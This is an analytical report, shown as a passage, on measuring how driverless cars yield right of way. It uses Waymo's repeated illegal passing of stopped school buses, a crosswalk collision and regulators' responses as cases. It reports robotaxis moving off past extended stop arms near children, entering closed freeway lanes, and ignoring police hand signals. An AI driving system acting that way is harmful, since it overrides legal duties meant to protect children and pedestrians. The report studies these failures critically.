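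The new measures separate all four scenarios, but this is weak evidence because Wenzel and Probst designed the measures to make these distinctions. The simulated human was also highly cooperative, and no real people rated the encounters. The criticism of the old measures is the result that carries over best to cars. Like those measures, time to collision and post-encroachment time don't show who gave way.

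The new measures work less well at a crosswalk. For the three cars, suppose that the two radii add up to 1.5 m, half the width of the car's path, and that the pedestrian stops at the edge of car A's path.

| Car | Conflict intensity | Car's responsibility | Pedestrian's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 s | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.7 s | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 s | 1 | 0 |

The responsibility measure correctly shows that the pedestrian had to resolve the conflict with car A, but conflict intensity ranks car A best. At 10 m/s, a car would reach the crosswalk slightly before she got to the middle of its path. Braking at first puts cars B and C on a more direct collision course with her, which raises their conflict intensity scores. Car A's conflict ends as soon as she stops.

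Responsibility also doesn't depend on who has priority, so a pedestrian who stops for a car with a green light gets the same score as one who stops for car A. A programmer could fix this by defining the violation as 1 minus the car's responsibility when the pedestrian has priority. Car A would then score 1 whether the pedestrian stops or is hit. But cars B and C would both score 0, and the formula would be undefined for a car that slowed so early that no conflict arose, because the initial conflict potential would be zero.

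The three-car example is a small check of this kind for pedestrian right of way, and it reveals faults in several indices. A proper test set would need many more cases, including pedestrians who cross against a red light, hesitate or turn back.

### When careful drivers count as violators

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recorded driving with rules on safe distance and speed limits, and found that drivers didn't strictly follow either. It concludes that autonomous vehicles need to know how people drive as well as what the rules are. But before changing an index to match human driving, an examiner should find out why drivers broke the rules.

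The rule may be too strict, as the following-distance rule was in the recordings of congested Chinese highways. When violations cluster in particular conditions, the formula probably lacks an exception for them.

The data may also be inaccurate. Suppose a recording gives a car's position every 0.1 s with a typical error of 10 cm. A speed calculated from two successive positions would typically be off by about 1.4 m/s, so a car that had stopped for a pedestrian could seem to be rolling faster than car C, which crossed the line at 1.1 m/s. The examiner can remeasure some of the violations with better sensors and see whether they disappear.

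When an index shows most drivers breaking a rule, they may really be breaking it. Speed limits, for example, are explicit and fairly easy to measure, so an index that shows widespread speeding is probably right. Raising the threshold until most drivers pass would only hide the violations.

To tell these explanations apart, the examiner needs drivers who can be judged careful without using the index. For example, driving instructors could drive a route with several crosswalks and follow the law as strictly as they can. If the index records many failures to yield for the instructors, the rule or the data is probably wrong. If it records few for them but many for ordinary drivers on the same route, the ordinary drivers are probably breaking the law.

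## What do public roads show about driverless cars and the duty to yield?

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), every state then requires drivers in both directions to stop on two-lane roads with no median, though states differ on wider roads. The duty applies whether or not a child is in the road.

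The school-bus rule is easier to formalise than most right-of-way rules. Cameras can see the bus's lights and stop sign, and the car only has to stay stopped until the bus turns off the lights and pulls in the sign. Waymo's driverless taxis still broke the rule many times in the 2025–26 school year.

### From Atlanta to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. It paused, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and that the agency thought similar incidents had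 probably happened before.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes drove past the stop arms of school buses. The cars had instructions to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove past the stop arm to get out of the way.

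Rulebooks are meant to prevent this kind of mistake in the order of rules. Both instructions make sense separately, but staying stopped for a bus with its stop arm out must take priority over getting out of its way. Waymo fixed the mistake by putting them in that order. The company installed the new software between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

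Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the district's lawyers, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or 1.5 times a week. In one case, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during school travel hours, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company declined to suspend service.

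Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because Waymo had only begun installing them that day and some cars may still have had the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four later violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Those are better evidence because every car had the updates by then.

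On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency says most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed, but it can lead to a new or wider recall.

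### The car that asked for help

The incident on 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't enforce rules, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was driving towards a stopped bus on a road with two through-lanes each way and no median. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

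The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it.

The November fix could therefore have worked as intended without preventing this violation. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recall explanation never fitted many of the videos, in which the cars didn't visibly stop or even slow down. Atlanta's district counts violations from May 2025, and the August software release can't have caused any that happened before it.

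A test of the driving software alone would also have missed the January violation, because the software stopped correctly and a person then gave the wrong answer. An index computed from the car's trajectory on the road would have caught it. The violation affects the children boarding the bus in the same way whether the mistake was made in the car or in Michigan.

### Twenty-four violations out of how many?

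Even the number of violations is uncertain. By late January, Blad reported 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta, while FOX 7 reported 24 in Austin. In November, Claims Journal repeated the older count of 19 for Austin and gave six for Atlanta. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post summarising the NHTSA document that opened the query, the document lists eight citations from Austin, and NHTSA keeps the total confidential. These sources differ in date and in whether they count videos, violations or citations.

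A larger difficulty is choosing the denominator for a violation rate. Austin's school police told FOX 7 that they had issued more than 7,000 violations for passing buses, so Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of the total, but Waymo also had a tiny share of the city's cars. Koopman compared 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars, a rate of about 12%, with a rough rate of 1% for other cars in the area, and concluded that the robotaxis were much worse.

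That comparison ignores how much each car drives. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 vehicles work out to about 1,000 miles a week per robotaxi. This report assumes that an ordinary car covers 250 miles a week, that Koopman's area has 560,000 cars, and that all the violations fall within 20 weeks. The last row uses a survey-based estimate, cited by Blad, of 42 million illegal passes a year nationwide, and assumes Americans drive 3.3 trillion miles a year.

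| Comparison | Waymo in Austin | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per 100 cars, Austin | 12 | 1.25 |
| Violations per million miles, Austin | 6 | 2.5 |
| Violations per million miles, Waymo in Austin against drivers nationwide | 6 | 13 |

Waymo looks almost ten times as bad as human drivers in the first row, more than twice as bad in the second and about twice as good in the third. The third comparison is the least reliable, because it compares violations recorded on camera with a survey estimate. The second isn't a fair test either, because a taxi that works all day in the city centre may meet more or fewer school buses per mile than a commuter does.

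Austin's police also pointed out that about 98% of drivers with one violation in the first semester did not get a second. Most drivers rarely get the chance to repeat the offence, so this figure doesn't show that people learn from a ticket and robotaxis don't, which is how Koopman reads it. If 7,000 violations fell at random on 560,000 cars, more than 99% of the cars with one violation would have no second, even if no driver learned anything. The robotaxi fleet, by contrast, meets buses every school day, and its cars share the same software, so one unfixed mistake will keep recurring.

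The proper denominator for a violation rate is the number of opportunities to yield, which here means the number of stopped buses each car met. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Blad reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told a local station that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and do better than human drivers. The statement doesn't give the number of those buses that had stopped, or how often human drivers pass stopped buses.

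### Measuring the rate properly

Waymo's sensor logs would leave out any school bus whose signals the car failed to recognise, so records from the buses would be a safer starting point. A school district could record when and where each bus extended its stop arm, and Waymo could supply its cars' positions at those times. Every car that approached a bus with enough room to stop would count as one opportunity to yield, whether or not it detected the bus.

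The data on human drivers should come from the same buses. Austin's buses already carry cameras, but the system picks out only apparent violations, so someone would have to go through a sample of complete recordings to count the drivers who stop. In the January incident, five human drivers and one Waymo car passed the bus. Those figures mean little without the number of drivers who stayed put, although they seem to favour Waymo.

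A driver stuck behind a stopped car can't pass the bus, so counting that driver as compliant would make human drivers look better than they are. The examiner could count only the first vehicle in each lane, then add the next one if the first drives off. On 12 January, the driver behind the Waymo car could break the law only because the Waymo car moved.

The examiner would also have to compare driving on similar roads at similar times of day. People may be more likely to pass a bus on a wide road, where it is several lanes away and the law is less familiar, than on a narrow street. If robotaxis mostly use wide roads, a citywide average for human drivers would be too strict a standard for them.

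Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo's reply to the new query, which says the company has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". This is encouraging, but citations depend on cameras and police, and few school buses run in the summer. If the cars had met 3,000 stopped buses in that time, and someone had checked every encounter and found no violations, the violation rate would probably be below 0.1%. Without the number of encounters, the lack of citations can't show how low the rate is.

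### Fewer injuries, same broken rule

Waymo's crash record is good. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. Waymo told FOX 7 that its cars have "12x fewer" crashes that injure pedestrians, which is the same claim, since one-twelfth of the human rate is a reduction of about 92%.

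The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reached a similar conclusion about crashes in general. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its overall crash rate was 68% lower, though it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

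These studies can be right even if robotaxis are bad at stopping for school buses. A collision happens only if the car passes a stopped bus, a child is in its path, and the car fails to avoid the child. A robotaxi may pass stopped buses more often than a human driver does but be much better at avoiding a child, as in this invented example.

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a stopped bus | 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
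| Child in the path when they do | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Fail to avoid the child | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Collisions per million stopped buses | 10 | 3 |

The robotaxis break the rule three times as often but have 70% fewer collisions. Waymo makes a similar argument in the NHTSA recall report, noting that the sensors for detecting people remained fully functional while the cars drove past buses.

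The lack of collisions in the recall report is also weak evidence that the passes were safe. NHTSA told FOX 7 that vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, an average of 3.6 a year. Even if illegal passes caused all of those deaths, there would be one death for roughly every 12 million illegal passes. A few dozen passes would almost certainly cause no deaths, whether a robotaxi or a careless person was driving.

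Crash studies also lag behind the software. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so the 56.7 million miles in the study by Kusano and colleagues all came before the August release that, according to the recall report, caused the problem. Koopman notes more generally that most of Waymo's miles were on other versions of its software. A large mileage total is good evidence about the versions used for those miles, but an update can introduce a failure to yield that none of them had.

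Koopman proposes that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver in each kind of situation. This is stricter than requiring fewer crashes overall, because good driving on one street can't make up for passing a stopped school bus on another, just as a human driver can't get out of a ticket by pointing to a clean accident record. Someone concerned only with injuries could object that taking a safer fleet off the road would send its passengers back to worse drivers. That objection has some force against a ban, but less against Austin's request to suspend service during school travel hours, though those add up to about eight hours a day.

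A car can also hit someone without an obvious failure to yield. In Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. At 6 mph, a car has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

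The comparison takes the car's situation as given, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly there. NHTSA (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and its investigation covers how the cars are meant to behave near schools at such times. A crash count includes this case but none of the bus violations.

### Crosswalks and school zones

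There is much less evidence on how often robotaxis yield at crosswalks, partly because crosswalks lack the cameras that school buses have on their stop arms. At the end of 2024, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Videos like these show that robotaxis sometimes fail to yield, but not how often, because one person at one crossing is a small and unusual sample, and a reporter testing the cars may wait or step out differently from other people.

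The Austin letter includes a related complaint that the car, after passing the bus with the student still in the road, continued through a crosswalk and an intersection where all other vehicles had stopped. It is unclear from the letter whether anyone was on the crosswalk, so this may or may not have been a second failure to yield.

A field study could measure yielding at crosswalks, as bus cameras could for buses. Observers would film a sample of crossings and record, for each robotaxi and human-driven car, whether a pedestrian was waiting or had stepped off the kerb, whether the car had room to stop, and who went first. The pedestrian's position matters because the legal duty to yield depends on it. The study should also record whether pedestrians jumped back or waved the car on, since a car that goes first after a wave hasn't taken the pedestrian's turn.

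On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the petitioner supplied links to three videos, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that the agency had not decided whether to grant the petition when it published the documents.

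Speeding makes a failure to yield more likely, though it isn't one itself. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², a car at 20 mph needs about 12 m to stop and one at 30 mph needs about 25 m. If a child steps out 15 m ahead, only the slower car can stop in time.

### What regulators now require

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways over violations that caused no collision or injury. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes in 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026, and the DMV called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes, and recalled it again because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. As with school buses, the cars moved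 off while they still had a duty to wait.

California police can also report such faults under Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Before then, officers had difficulty citing a car with no driver for a moving violation. The law sets no maximum number or rate of violations. The notices will give the DMV a count of only the violations officers see, so a company with more cars, or one that operates where there are more police, could receive more notices without driving any worse.

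The United Nations has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems that many countries could apply. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote in June. The draft relies mainly on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues with evidence that the system is safe enough, and on audits, tests and monitoring after release. It requires vehicles to follow local traffic rules but sets no numerical limit on how often they may fail to give way.

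Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to requiring a violation rate. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, but does not set a number for that risk. The government must publish a statement of safety principles to guide that judgement, and the principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government gathered evidence on the principles in 2025 and has planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

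Regulators applying the British test would have to decide whether to measure the risk per mile, per trip or per yielding opportunity. A robotaxi that failed to yield at one crosswalk in 50 but met only one pedestrian every 100 miles would commit one violation every 5,000 miles. A person who crossed in front of these cars twice a day would be denied the right of way about once every 25 days, even though the rate per mile might seem acceptably low.
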